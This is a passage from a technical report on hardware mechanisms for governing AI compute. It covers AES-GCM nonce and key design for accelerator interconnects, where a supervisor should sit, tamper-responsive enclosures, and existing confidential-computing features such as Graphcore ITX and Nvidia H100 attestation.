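Putting a counter in each nonce is easier than switching to a new session key every three minutes. Switching seems feasible, but if 72 accelerators all communicate with one another, each supervisor would have to deliver 71 new keys every time, and the receivers would have to change keys without losing packets. In the layout that Dworkin suggests, 4 bytes of the nonce identify the device and the other 8 hold a counter that goes up by one with every packet. These nonces can't repeat until the counter runs out, so the limit of 2<sup>32</sup> messages doesn't apply to them. At 24 million packets per second, the counter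 would last about 24,000 years. Dworkin also suggests a cap on the total data per key, which the card would reach after about 93 years, still far longer than any job.

A supervisor may have several encryption circuits running in parallel with the same key. If they all started counting from zero, they would repeat one another's nonces. McGrew, one of GCM's two designers, recommends giving each circuit its own fixed number to include in the nonce. *Hazel* (2025), a design for encrypted storage shared by several machines, solves a similar problem by allocating counters separately for each partition, so the machines don't have to coordinate constantly.

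A receiver that keeps track of the counter can also reject any packet it has already seen. Without this check, AES-GCM would not stop an attacker from recording a valid packet and sending it again later.

The main danger is that a supervisor might lose count of the nonces it has used. If the power fails and the counter restarts at zero with the old key, every nonce repeats. An owner who wanted to cheat could cut the power deliberately. Dworkin requires the hardware either to recover without repeating a nonce or to stop encrypting until it has a new key. The simplest rule for a supervisor is probably never to keep a session key through a restart. Large training runs restart several times a day, so the supervisors would repeat steps four to seven just as often.

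NIST is revising the AES-GCM standard partly because of the limit on random nonces. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called the limit a significant problem. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version, wGCM, with 24-byte nonces and a limit of 2<sup>64</sup> messages per key, but there was no draft text as of June 2026. *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* (Gueron, 2025) keeps AES-GCM but derives the keys that encrypt the data from a 24-byte random nonce and a 32-byte root key. The IRTF, a research body linked to the internet's standards organisation, suggests AES-GCM-SIV for any system that can't guarantee unique nonces, though it runs at about two-thirds of AES-GCM's speed. Supervisors don't need any of these alternatives if they can reliably use a counter to generate nonces.

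### One key per sender or one per channel?

Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, so 72 accelerators that all communicate with one another need 72 keys. A separate key for each one-way channel would require 72 × 71 = 5,112 keys.

Sharing one key among all of a sender's receivers saves encryption work when an accelerator sends the same data to many others, as often happens in AI work. The supervisor encrypts a gigabyte once for all 71 receivers, rather than 71 times as it would with one key per channel. Sharing doesn't reduce the work of delivering keys, because each of the 72 supervisors still has to encrypt a key for each of 71 receivers, which makes 5,112 deliveries in either case.

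The drawback is that every supervisor in this cluster holds all 72 session keys. An attacker who breaks into one enclosure and extracts the keys can read everything the 72 accelerators send one another, provided the attacker can also tap the cables. The attacker can also impersonate any accelerator, because the key that decrypts accelerator A's messages also encrypts new ones that look like A's. With one key per channel, the attacker could read only what the other accelerators sent to the compromised device, and could send false data only in that device's name.

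Petrie and Aarne suggest making forgery harder by having each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of the hashes of its past messages. Suppose an attacker has taken A's session key from device B and uses it to send forged packets to C. When A's next signature arrives, C's supervisor compares it with the hashes of the packets it accepted as A's. They don't match, so the supervisor can detect that something is wrong.

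The signature exposes a forgery only after it has arrived. If A sends 100 GB per second and signs once a second, C could act on up to 100 GB of false data before the signature reveals it. Signing more often would shorten this delay but add slow public-key operations. The system must also account for lost packets, because a missing packet changes the hash just as a forged one does. Signatures don't prevent eavesdropping, so an attacker with A's session key can decrypt A's traffic until A changes the key.

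Some other systems use even fewer keys. Ultra Ethernet, a new networking standard for AI clusters, gains efficiency by using group keys within a trusted environment, according to heise online's *This is what the new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters should look like*. A single group key for the whole cluster would suit a supervisor badly, because all members could decrypt each other's messages and the keys would no longer enforce the one-way channels that the authority approved.

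Separate keys for every channel would not have to take much memory. In *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026) propose that devices calculate keys when they need them, from a few root keys and information carried in the packet. The sender would still have to encrypt the same data many times, and anyone who stole a root key could calculate all the keys derived from it.

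### Switches that add up data

During training, the accelerators repeatedly add up their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same correction. If they do this among themselves, each accelerator sends about twice the data in its gradients. Some switches can do the addition instead, so each accelerator sends its gradients to the switch once and gets back the total. According to *Flare* (2021), which presents a design for such a switch, this halves the data each machine sends.

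A switch can't add up gradients encrypted with AES-GCM, because each sender's numbers are encrypted with different pads and no key will decrypt the sum. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that switches that add gradients would have to be flexHEG nodes themselves. Such a switch would decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the total with its own session key.

Any switch that did arithmetic would need a supervisor and a place inside a secure enclosure, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has nine NVLink switches. A switch that added up gradients for the whole rack would also hold a key from every accelerator, which would make it a very attractive target. Ordinary switches need no keys because they only read the headers, but using them would mean about twice the traffic.

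*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) suggests another option for future work, a type of encryption that allows addition without decryption. In the Paillier system, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum. The switch could then work without any keys. The drawback for a supervisor is that anyone else on the path could add to the encrypted numbers without a key, and a tag that detected every change would also reject the switch's total.

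The same paper suggests that some operators might leave training traffic unencrypted because the gain in speed is so large. A supervisor whose job is to control who can read the traffic doesn't have that option.

### A rough estimate of the cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing power needed to encrypt its traffic. AES with a 256-bit key processes each block in 14 rounds of about 4 operations per byte, so they assume about 50 operations per byte. They add 50% for the tag, for a total of 75. They multiply this by the number of bytes per second and divide by the H100's top speed for 8-bit whole numbers, 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

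| Traffic | Bytes per second | Estimated share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 billion | about 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | about 11% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 billion | about 0.5% |

Their PCIe calculation contains a misprint, repeating the memory figure of 3,000 billion bytes per second. The correct figure of 128 billion gives their stated 0.5%.

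These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. Their denominator is a matrix multiplication speed, and an H100 performs the steps of AES much more slowly. The percentages are better read as a guide to the size and power consumption of a separate encryption circuit, and Petrie and Aarne do refer to "computing power / energy / board space". A circuit that finishes one 16-byte block per cycle at a billion cycles per second can handle 16 GB per second. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 56 such circuits, and encrypting all memory traffic would take about 188.

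Encrypting both kinds of link would take about 4% of the computing power altogether. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could accept an extra cost of 1 or 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. If losing 4% of the computing power adds roughly 4% to the cost, encrypted links would be affordable under regulation but unlikely to spread without it.

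Memory encryption is a harder case, but flexHEG may not need it. The memory is inside the same secure enclosure as the chip, so encrypting it would mainly protect against someone who had already broken into the enclosure or could read the memory from outside with scanning equipment.

Hua and colleagues built a small accelerator with memory encryption on a reprogrammable chip, using three dedicated AES circuits. Encryption slowed four image-recognition networks by at most about 3%. Most of the slowdown came from the limited speed of the AES circuits, and adding a fourth would have cut it to 1.9%. The result is encouraging, but the prototype handled far less data than an H100 and did not check the memory for tampering.

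Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* that a single AES circuit is too slow for an accelerator's memory, while several in parallel take up too much of the chip. Checking for tampering adds memory traffic, because the accelerator must also store and fetch the tags. Their solution makes several pads from one AES circuit with a little extra logic, but they have tested it only in simulation. Slowdowns on commercial accelerators, which a later section covers, depend heavily on how the manufacturer implements the encryption.

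### Checking only a random sample

For supervisors that can't keep up with all the traffic, Petrie and Aarne propose a less demanding scheme that leaves the data unencrypted and authenticates only some of it. The sender privately gives the receiver a key and a random seed. Both sides use the seed to determine which blocks of data will carry a genuine tag, on average about one in N. The other blocks carry fake tags that look the same to anyone without the key. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags, so even an attacker who stole a supervisor wouldn't learn exactly which changes would go undetected.

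The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many blocks they change. If the receiver checks a fraction f of all blocks and the attacker alters m of them without knowing which ones count, the chance of detecting at least one change is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>.

Suppose one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of those, so f is 0.005. An attacker who alters a single block has a 99.5% chance of going undetected. The chance of detection rises to about 50% with 138 altered blocks and to over 99% with 1,000.

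The scheme could therefore catch someone who replaces a large part of a model's weights, but probably not someone who changes one important number. Petrie and Aarne suggest marking some blocks, such as those that report how many operations an accelerator has done, so that they always get a genuine tag. They also want the tagging hardware to run constantly, because an attacker who could see it switch on and off would know which blocks to leave alone. If a check fails, the supervisor should slow the traffic at a somewhat unpredictable time, because an immediate response would let the attacker test changes on one device before trying them on the rest.

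Saving effort in this way gives up secrecy completely. Anyone who taps the cable can read the weights and the users' questions, and an unapproved accelerator can receive data as easily as an approved one. The scheme therefore can't enforce a rule about who receives the data, though it might support a rule about counting operations, where it matters most that the reports are true.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

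Even full AES-GCM encryption leaves the header readable, and the encrypted data is exactly as long as the original. Someone who taps a cable without the keys can therefore see each packet's source device, destination device, timing and size.

The size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal a lot about the accelerators' work. Training tends to produce regular bursts of traffic as the accelerators exchange gradients after each batch, so an observer could count the batches and get a rough idea of the model's size from the amount of data in each burst. When a chatbot streams its answer token by token, the number of packets shows how long the answer is, and small differences in their size may show the length of each token. A program on the accelerator can also vary the size and timing of its packets to send a hidden message.

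A packet's destination can depend on what a user has typed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to only a few of the model's experts. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the experts are on different accelerators, the choice of experts determines where the packets go, so the addresses may reveal something about the text even though the text is encrypted.

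## Where must the supervisor sit so that traffic cannot go around it?

Encryption protects only the data that passes through the encrypting circuit. If an accelerator has another way to send data out, a program can use it to send readable data to anyone, regardless of what the authority has approved.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. For an accelerator, this means that every path in or out must pass through the supervisor.

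### The ways out of a server tray

An NVL72 rack holds its accelerators in trays, with two circuit boards per tray. According to Petrie and Aarne, each board has two accelerators, a host CPU, two network cards and the outgoing NVLink connections. Data can therefore leave an accelerator over NVLink, through a network card or through the host.

Other paths carry little or no data in normal use. The management controller has its own network, and each tray has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. Chips also have debug ports, which engineers use during testing to read and change a chip's internal state. An owner who found a working debug port might be able to read the memory or alter the supervisor without using the normal links, so the manufacturer would have to disable these ports permanently or keep them inside the enclosure.

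Direct memory access makes the spare slots more dangerous. It lets one device read another's memory without involving a processor, and Nvidia supports it for devices made by other companies. Somebody could plug a device into an empty slot and copy the weights from the accelerator's memory. Servers usually have hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, but the owner controls the host software that configures it.

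Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the supervisor in a spare slot, where it could use direct memory access to check what the accelerator is working on. This would be easy to install but hard to trust, because the data passes through several components on its way to the slot. A skilled attacker could replace it with false data while the accelerator kept working on the real data.

An interlock is much harder to fool because it is part of the data path. It passes on the same data it inspects, so an attacker who feeds it false data also feeds false data to the accelerator.

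### Seven positions for the supervisor

The table compares the main options. The memory, NVLink and PCIe speeds are for Nvidia's H100, and newer chips have faster links.

| Position | What it can inspect | What can bypass it | Speed it must handle | Can it go into existing systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | All links, plus memory and instructions if the designer connects them | Very little, if it covers every port | About 1 TB/s for NVLink and PCIe together, and 3 TB/s more for memory | Only as new firmware for processors already on the chip |
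| On a chiplet beside the die | Any link that the designer routes through it | Any link routed elsewhere | As for the die | No |
| Inside high-bandwidth memory | Stored weights, gradients and results | Data that stays in the die's own cache | 3 TB/s | No |
| In the network card | Traffic to other racks | NVLink and the host's other connections | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | Yes |
| In an NVLink switch | Traffic between accelerators in the rack | Network cards and the host | 900 GB/s per accelerator | Possibly, by replacing the switch |
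| On the host CPU | Users' requests, kernels and data that it handles itself | NVLink, and network cards that read memory directly | Up to 128 GB/s per accelerator over PCIe | Yes, as software |
| At the facility edge | Traffic on the guarded lines into and out of the building | Everything that stays inside | The site's external connection | Yes |

The supervisor would be most secure on the accelerator die. Nvidia's chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors, and one group of them has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. On the die, the supervisor could check data before it reached any wire that an attacker could easily tap. To tamper with the supervisor, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. The factory would also print the supervisor and the accelerator together, so nobody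 could divert a batch of chips before the supervisor was added.

But only the chip's designer can put a supervisor there, and outsiders would have to check it inside a secret design. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a separate block of circuitry that the designer could publish. New firmware for the existing processors would be quicker, but auditors would find it harder to confirm that a proprietary chip was running the firmware as intended.

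A chiplet is a small separate die in the same package as the accelerator. A single published design could serve several companies' accelerators, which would make auditing easier. The main difficulty is space, because the memory has to be very close to the accelerator die to respond quickly, and a chiplet would need some of the same space.

High-bandwidth memory is an attractive place for the supervisor because all leading accelerators use it and it is hard to make, so someone trying to cheat could not easily find a substitute. A supervisor there could take snapshots of the weights. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, this memory had little or no programmable logic, but its manufacturers were trying to add some.

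A supervisor in the memory could withhold the weights, but it could not tell whether the accelerator was reading them for its next calculation or to send them to an unauthorized recipient. Controlling channels would also require a second supervisor at the outgoing links.

A supervisor on the host CPU is the easiest to deploy, and it can inspect kernels before they reach the accelerator. But once accelerators are running, they can exchange data over NVLink without the host. The host is also a large, complicated processor built for speed, and researchers sometimes find flaws in its protections. A guard at the facility edge, like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, has far less traffic to handle but cannot detect which accelerators inside are working together.

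### Why the network card misses traffic inside the rack

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a supervisor that someone other than the chip's designer could build. Modern cards already have encryption circuits and programmable processors. Operators can also replace them, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro cards already act as a security boundary between its cloud customers.

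The network card sits between the server and the rest of the data centre, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through it. Suppose the chatbot's accelerators A, B and C and the idle accelerator D are all in one rack, and the only supervisors are in the network cards. When A sends data to B, the data travels over NVLink through a switch in the rack and never reaches a network card. A can send data to D the same way, even though the authority approved no such channel, and D can then send it to any destination that D's own card allows.

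The unsupervised traffic could also be much larger than the supervised traffic, because an H100's NVLink connections can carry nine times as much data as a fast network card.

If only the network cards contain supervisors, an authority can therefore decide which racks may communicate, but not which accelerators within a rack may. That may be enough to limit the size of training runs, since the 72 accelerators in a rack are a tiny fraction of the thousands that a large run needs. But it doesn't prevent one customer from receiving another's data when the two share a rack.

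It also makes every card in the rack critical. A rack has 72 cards, two on each board, and if an owner replaced just one with an unsupervised card, any accelerator in the rack could send data to it over NVLink. The host CPUs need a guard too, because they have other connections to the outside.

Putting supervisors in the NVLink switches would cover the missing traffic, but they would have to handle data at a much higher rate. At 900 GB/s per accelerator, the rack's 72 accelerators have a combined NVLink bandwidth of about 65 TB/s, or 7.2 TB/s for each of its nine switches. The network cards would still need their own supervisors. An interlock on each accelerator's own links avoids the need for separate supervisors in the switches and network cards, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues preferred it in their interim report.

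Putting the supervisor in the network card is also difficult in practice because the biggest cloud companies already have their own network hardware, encryption and methods for setting up clusters. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could probably replace them with flexHEG versions, but at considerable cost.

### Treating the accelerator as a black box

If the interlock covers every path, auditors don't need to trust the accelerator. Even if the accelerator contains faulty circuits or a hidden program that tries to send data to a forbidden address, the data still has to cross the interlock, which encrypts it only for approved receivers. The same supervisor could therefore guard a new type of accelerator without the accelerator's designer revealing how it works.

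The interlock has to keep up with the fastest link it guards, so a new generation of accelerators may need a new interlock. To limit the redesign, Petrie and Aarne suggest leaving most of the data handling to ordinary network circuits. The supervisor would have access to a buffer through which all the data passes, and would directly control the encryption hardware. In an easier version, the supervisor would only read the buffer, and would have to rely on other circuits to encrypt the data for the right receivers.

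Petrie and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the supervisor could rely on its own clock and the data entering and leaving the chip. From these it might work out how long a job ran and how much data the job exchanged, but not which calculations the accelerator performed.

The supervisor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could repeat about 0.5% of the work. The supervisor would need to read the inputs and results from the accelerator's memory, but the accelerator might supply false ones. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake a whole job if the memory readings could be false but the network traffic was genuine.

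The supervisor can sometimes supply data itself so that it has nothing to check. For example, it could write random starting weights into the memory to prove that a training run started from scratch. Petrie and colleagues consider this better than trying to test whether weights supplied by the owner are random.

### Keeping the owner's hands off the wires

The supervisor's position matters little if the owner can open the server and solder a wire that bypasses the supervisor. The simplest protection is an enclosure that shows whether someone has tampered with it. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use seals and round-the-clock cameras to detect tampering, and data centres usually have cameras. Attackers can defeat some seals, including Cold War designs, but defeating the seals on thousands of accelerators unnoticed would be much harder than defeating one.

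A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering on its own. One design has a fine conducting pattern in its walls. A sensor constantly measures the pattern's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage changes and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off, since an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the server.

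The enclosure erases its keys and data to protect secrets, but it also has to destroy the accelerator to stop an owner from using it without a supervisor. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, a method that would also work on existing accelerators. A chip designer could instead add thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and design the chip to fail once they close. A more experimental option is to burn the chip with nanothermite, which releases intense heat when ignited.

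A physically unclonable function, or PUF, needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny physical differences in a component, such as the conducting pattern in the enclosure's wall. Breaking the wall changes these differences and so destroys the key. Without the key, the device cannot sign attestations or decrypt its data. But producing the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

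A PUF is also less reliable for disabling an accelerator. Its key could decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs to run, so breaking the enclosure would leave the chip without that firmware. But the same firmware might work on every accelerator of that model. If one rogue employee leaked an unencrypted copy, the owner could use it on all of them.

The strongest enclosures for sale protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state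 attackers as an open challenge.

An attacker may not need to touch the wires. Most fast chips sit face down in their package, with bare silicon on top. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who removes the lid can watch transistors switch or use a laser to cause errors, as TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains. In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a group of chips with a second die of sensors bonded over this surface. If someone removes the sensor die, the chip won't start.

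AMD says these chips are not tamper-proof and doesn't expect to have samples until the second half of 2027. They are adaptable chips for uses such as defence and networking, not AI accelerators for data centres. Adding the same protection to an accelerator would be harder because the sensor die would cover the surface through which most of the heat escapes.

### A chip, a tray or a rack?

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall goes between the chip and its cooler, all that heat has to pass through the wall. Petrie and colleagues calculated the effect of a 2 cm copper wall on a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres. The temperature difference across the wall is the heat per unit of area, times the wall's thickness, divided by copper's ability to conduct heat:

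(700 / 0.00082) × 0.02 / 401 ≈ 42°C.

The chip would run at about 62°C if the outside of the wall stayed at 20°C. A 2 mm wall would reduce that 42°C difference to about 4°C but would be easier to cut through. A wall with sensors in it would probably conduct heat less well than solid copper.

The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well. With air cooling, the enclosure needs openings, which designers could fill with metal foam so that no tool has a straight path inside. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape, although tests of this method used only metal probes. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant would need to cross the wall.

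Repairs are easier with small enclosures because each one has fewer hardware problems. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 interruptions were unexpected, there were about 360 hardware problems among 16,000 accelerators in 54 days. At that rate, an enclosure with one accelerator would have a problem about every six and a half years, a tray of four about every 20 months, and a rack of 72 about once a month.

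A restart may fix some of these problems without anyone opening the enclosure. But if a quarter of them permanently disabled an accelerator, a sealed rack with four spare accelerators would run out of spares in about a year and a half. The operator would then have to run the rack with fewer accelerators or open the enclosure under supervision. Repair visits also make tampering easier to disguise. Spares work better in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip leaves a gap in the routes between the others.

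Large enclosures are nevertheless faster to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack instead of fitting closely around a particular chip. A sealed rack would also suit supervisors in the network cards, since nobody outside could tap the unsupervised NVLink cables. But an attacker who opened the rack would get 72 accelerators, and a larger enclosure has more wall in which to find a weak point.

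### Who makes the supervisor?

A supervisor with a hidden flaw could be worse than none, because others would rely on its signed statements. States are an especially difficult case, since a state bound by a treaty might help design the hardware that checks its compliance. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state secretly designing an enclosure to be vulnerable to one specific kind of laser attack.

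The usual answer is to publish the design so that everyone can look for flaws. To check that the factory followed it, inspectors would also have to pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the circuits with the design.

Hidden circuits can be very small. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which University of Florida researchers altered part of an AES encryption circuit so that a certain three-byte sequence in the data made it leak the encryption key through a status light, one bit at a time. Their AI assistant, VeriChat, found extra memory elements in the design file, and a simulation confirmed the leak.

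This shows that automated checks can work, but the researchers had planted the circuit themselves, so the tool was looking for a known kind of flaw. It also examined a design file, not a finished chip. A real saboteur would probably choose a longer trigger. Random data has about a 1 in 17 million chance per cycle of matching three given bytes, so at a billion cycles per second it would typically set off this trigger within a fraction of a second, but it would practically never set off a 16-byte one.

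Petrie and Aarne suggest building the supervisor from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. A factory that wanted to sabotage an FPGA wouldn't know which part would later hold the encryption key, and the user could keep rearranging the circuits. But in September 2026 AMD acknowledged that a researcher had recovered some of the secret configuration of an older FPGA by probing it optically from the back. An open supervisor's configuration isn't secret, but similar methods might expose its keys.

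Another safeguard is to buy three supervisors from different manufacturers, run the same code on all of them and follow the majority. A single corrupted supervisor then couldn't approve a forbidden channel or block a permitted one. Voting doesn't protect secrets, though. If all three hold the session key, any one of them could leak it.

The supervisor also has to reach the data centre with its accelerator. If they are separate chips, somebody could divert accelerators from the factory before the supervisors are attached. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing them cryptographically, so that an accelerator won't run without its own supervisor. This requires cooperation from the accelerator's designer and trusting at least that part of the black box.

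### How soon could this exist?

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might use the same hardware well beyond that. Supervisors built into the accelerators could not have met this target. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimated that a new generation of accelerators then takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the previous one from frontier AI development. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer seriously begins, so one that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

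Adding supervisors to existing accelerators could be faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take two to four years if the parts fit easily into current systems, and that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. Designing the supervisor's processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years.

In the IFP essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose funding a $30 million programme with a more limited aim. It would produce a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting, which the industry would then develop into a product. They argue that companies are unlikely to build the prototype on their own because none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives.

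The prototypes described publicly are much simpler than the full design. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use. This could help check what kind of work it is doing, but a power meter cannot block or encrypt a channel.

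*New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms* offers funding for designs and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, with a preference for firmware updates and additions to existing chips.

Private investors have mostly funded related products. Lucid Computing, a company of fifteen people, raised $13 million in November 2026 for technology that proves where an AI model runs, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Its product provides evidence about a job but is not an interlock. Fortaegis, a Dutch company, raised $50 million for chips that generate keys from their own physical variations, much as a PUF does. IO+'s *Startup Fortaegis raises $50M for chip security* (2026) reports that the company plans to start commercial production in 2027. Such keys could be useful in a supervisor, but Fortaegis isn't building one for accelerators.

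AMD's new chips may be the most relevant of these products, since they are adaptable and their intended uses include data-centre networking (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). Someone could conceivably build a supervised network card around one, but samples are due only in late 2027, so the card could hardly be in large-scale use that year. The 2027 target therefore looks out of reach for any design that needs new hardware, which leaves firmware and the security features accelerators already have.

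## How far do today's accelerators already do this?

Several accelerators can already encrypt some of their traffic, check their own firmware and attest to the code they are running. Manufacturers added these features for confidential computing, to protect a customer's data from the operator of a rented machine.

The customer's program runs in an enclave, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. But the hardware lets the customer choose where the program sends its data, whereas a supervisor would have to restrict the customer too.

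Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the example of a personal AI assistant running in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The attestation proves that the enclave is running the right program. But that program sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude model, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the data. The user presumably wanted this, but a program that sent stolen weights to a foreign server could get an equally valid attestation.

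Operators can also choose not to use an enclave, and a program's attestation doesn't show what else the operator is running. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator secretly diverted 1% of this capacity, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 116 days.

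### Releasing keys only to approved destinations

A service that controls who gets the decryption keys can also control where data may go. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes such a service for model weights. The encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage, and a key management service holds their key. An enclave that needs the weights creates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation containing the public key. The service checks the attestation's signature and the hash of the enclave's code. If both are acceptable, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

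The same method could control an accelerator's output. In the small chatbot cluster, A is allowed to send to B but not to D. Suppose A encrypts everything it sends with a key that the service controls. When B requests the key, the service checks that B is genuine, that it is running approved code and that the channel from A to B is on the approved list. D might pass the first two checks, but it would fail the third and get no key. The service would have the same role as the outside authority in flexHEG.

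This works only if A can't send unencrypted data and the program on A can't choose a different key. In ordinary confidential computing, the customer's software chooses the keys for its own connections, so it could encrypt a second copy for anyone. To prevent this, hardware or firmware that the program can't change would have to encrypt all outgoing data.

Anyone who can edit the service's policy can add a destination. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service belongs to the model owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can grant themselves access to the weights. The owner could run the service on a separate machine, but would have to build it securely and check attestations correctly. The owner could also run the service inside the enclave. If its code included the list of approved destinations, nobody could change the list without changing the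 attested hash.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it leaks data, so somebody has to read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved audit the source code. Each party can check that the finished program matches the source by compiling the source independently and comparing the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest using a general-purpose program that can load many different models, because it would need fewer changes and therefore fewer audits.

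The hash must also cover the program's settings. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If the hash didn't cover the setting that holds the address for outgoing data, the operator could redirect the data without affecting the attestation.

Controlling keys restricts access only to data that somebody has already encrypted. An owner who trains a new model on their own data doesn't need those keys and can run the accelerator in its ordinary mode. Key release could protect a developer's weights from thieves, but it couldn't enforce a rule on an uncooperative owner unless the accelerator could not run in its ordinary mode.

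### A job with its receivers listed in advance

Microsoft and the British chipmaker Graphcore built a system that comes fairly close to destination control. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes this system, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which is an experimental addition to Graphcore's GC200 accelerator. IPU stands for Intelligence Processing Unit, Graphcore's name for its accelerators. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores and about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory.

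A protected job gets the whole IPU to itself, so nobody can spy on it by running another program on the same IPU. Before the job starts, a security chip on the same board waits for existing transfers to finish, switches the IPU to a trusted mode and wipes its memory. In this mode, the host can't read the IPU's memory or change its settings. The IPU can leave the mode only through a reset, which wipes the memory again.

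Suppose a hospital wants to provide data to train a company's model. The company compiles the training program on its own computer, which also produces a job manifest listing who may receive the finished model. Both parties encrypt their files and upload them. The security chip then signs an attestation that covers the manifest, the IPU's settings and the identities of both parties. If the hospital and the company are satisfied with the attestation, they release their keys to the security chip and can go offline. When training ends, the IPU encrypts the trained model with a key that only the receivers on the manifest can get.

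The encryption takes place where the IPU connects to the host over PCIe. Two AES-GCM circuits handle each direction, at 16 gigabytes per second each, which matches the full speed of the connection. They process frames of up to 1 KB. The compiler gives each frame a nonce based on its data stream and its position in that stream. This prevents nonces from repeating under one key and lets the IPU detect when the host replays or reorders frames. The ITX hardware on the IPU takes up less than 1% of its area.

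Graphcore's compiler also fixes every transfer before the job starts, including transfers between cores and to the host, so an inspector could in principle check all the channels in advance. This would be harder with a GPU because the host's software controls the work while the job runs. But a fixed plan is less convenient for a chatbot whose users come and go, and Vaswani and colleagues suggest adding a trusted server to collect and re-encrypt the users' requests.

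ITX could also give a regulator some control over a training run. The key for saved snapshots of the model depends on a secret random number from each party, so a job can resume from a snapshot only if they all agree. If a regulator were one of the parties, it could refuse, and the run could not continue after the next crash. Vaswani and colleagues don't propose this use, and their prototype could not yet resume jobs securely. The owner could also avoid the regulator's control by running the IPU in its normal mode.

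### Does the host have to be trusted?

The host in ITX only passes along encrypted data, but Nvidia's design relies on the host much more. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 accelerator has its own attestation and encrypts data sent over PCIe. The driver that checks this attestation and sets up the encrypted channel runs on the host CPU, so the CPU needs its own enclave, using security features from a company such as Intel or AMD. Software in this enclave handles the data unencrypted, then encrypts it again for the accelerator.

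In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification still depend on an enclave on the CPU, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

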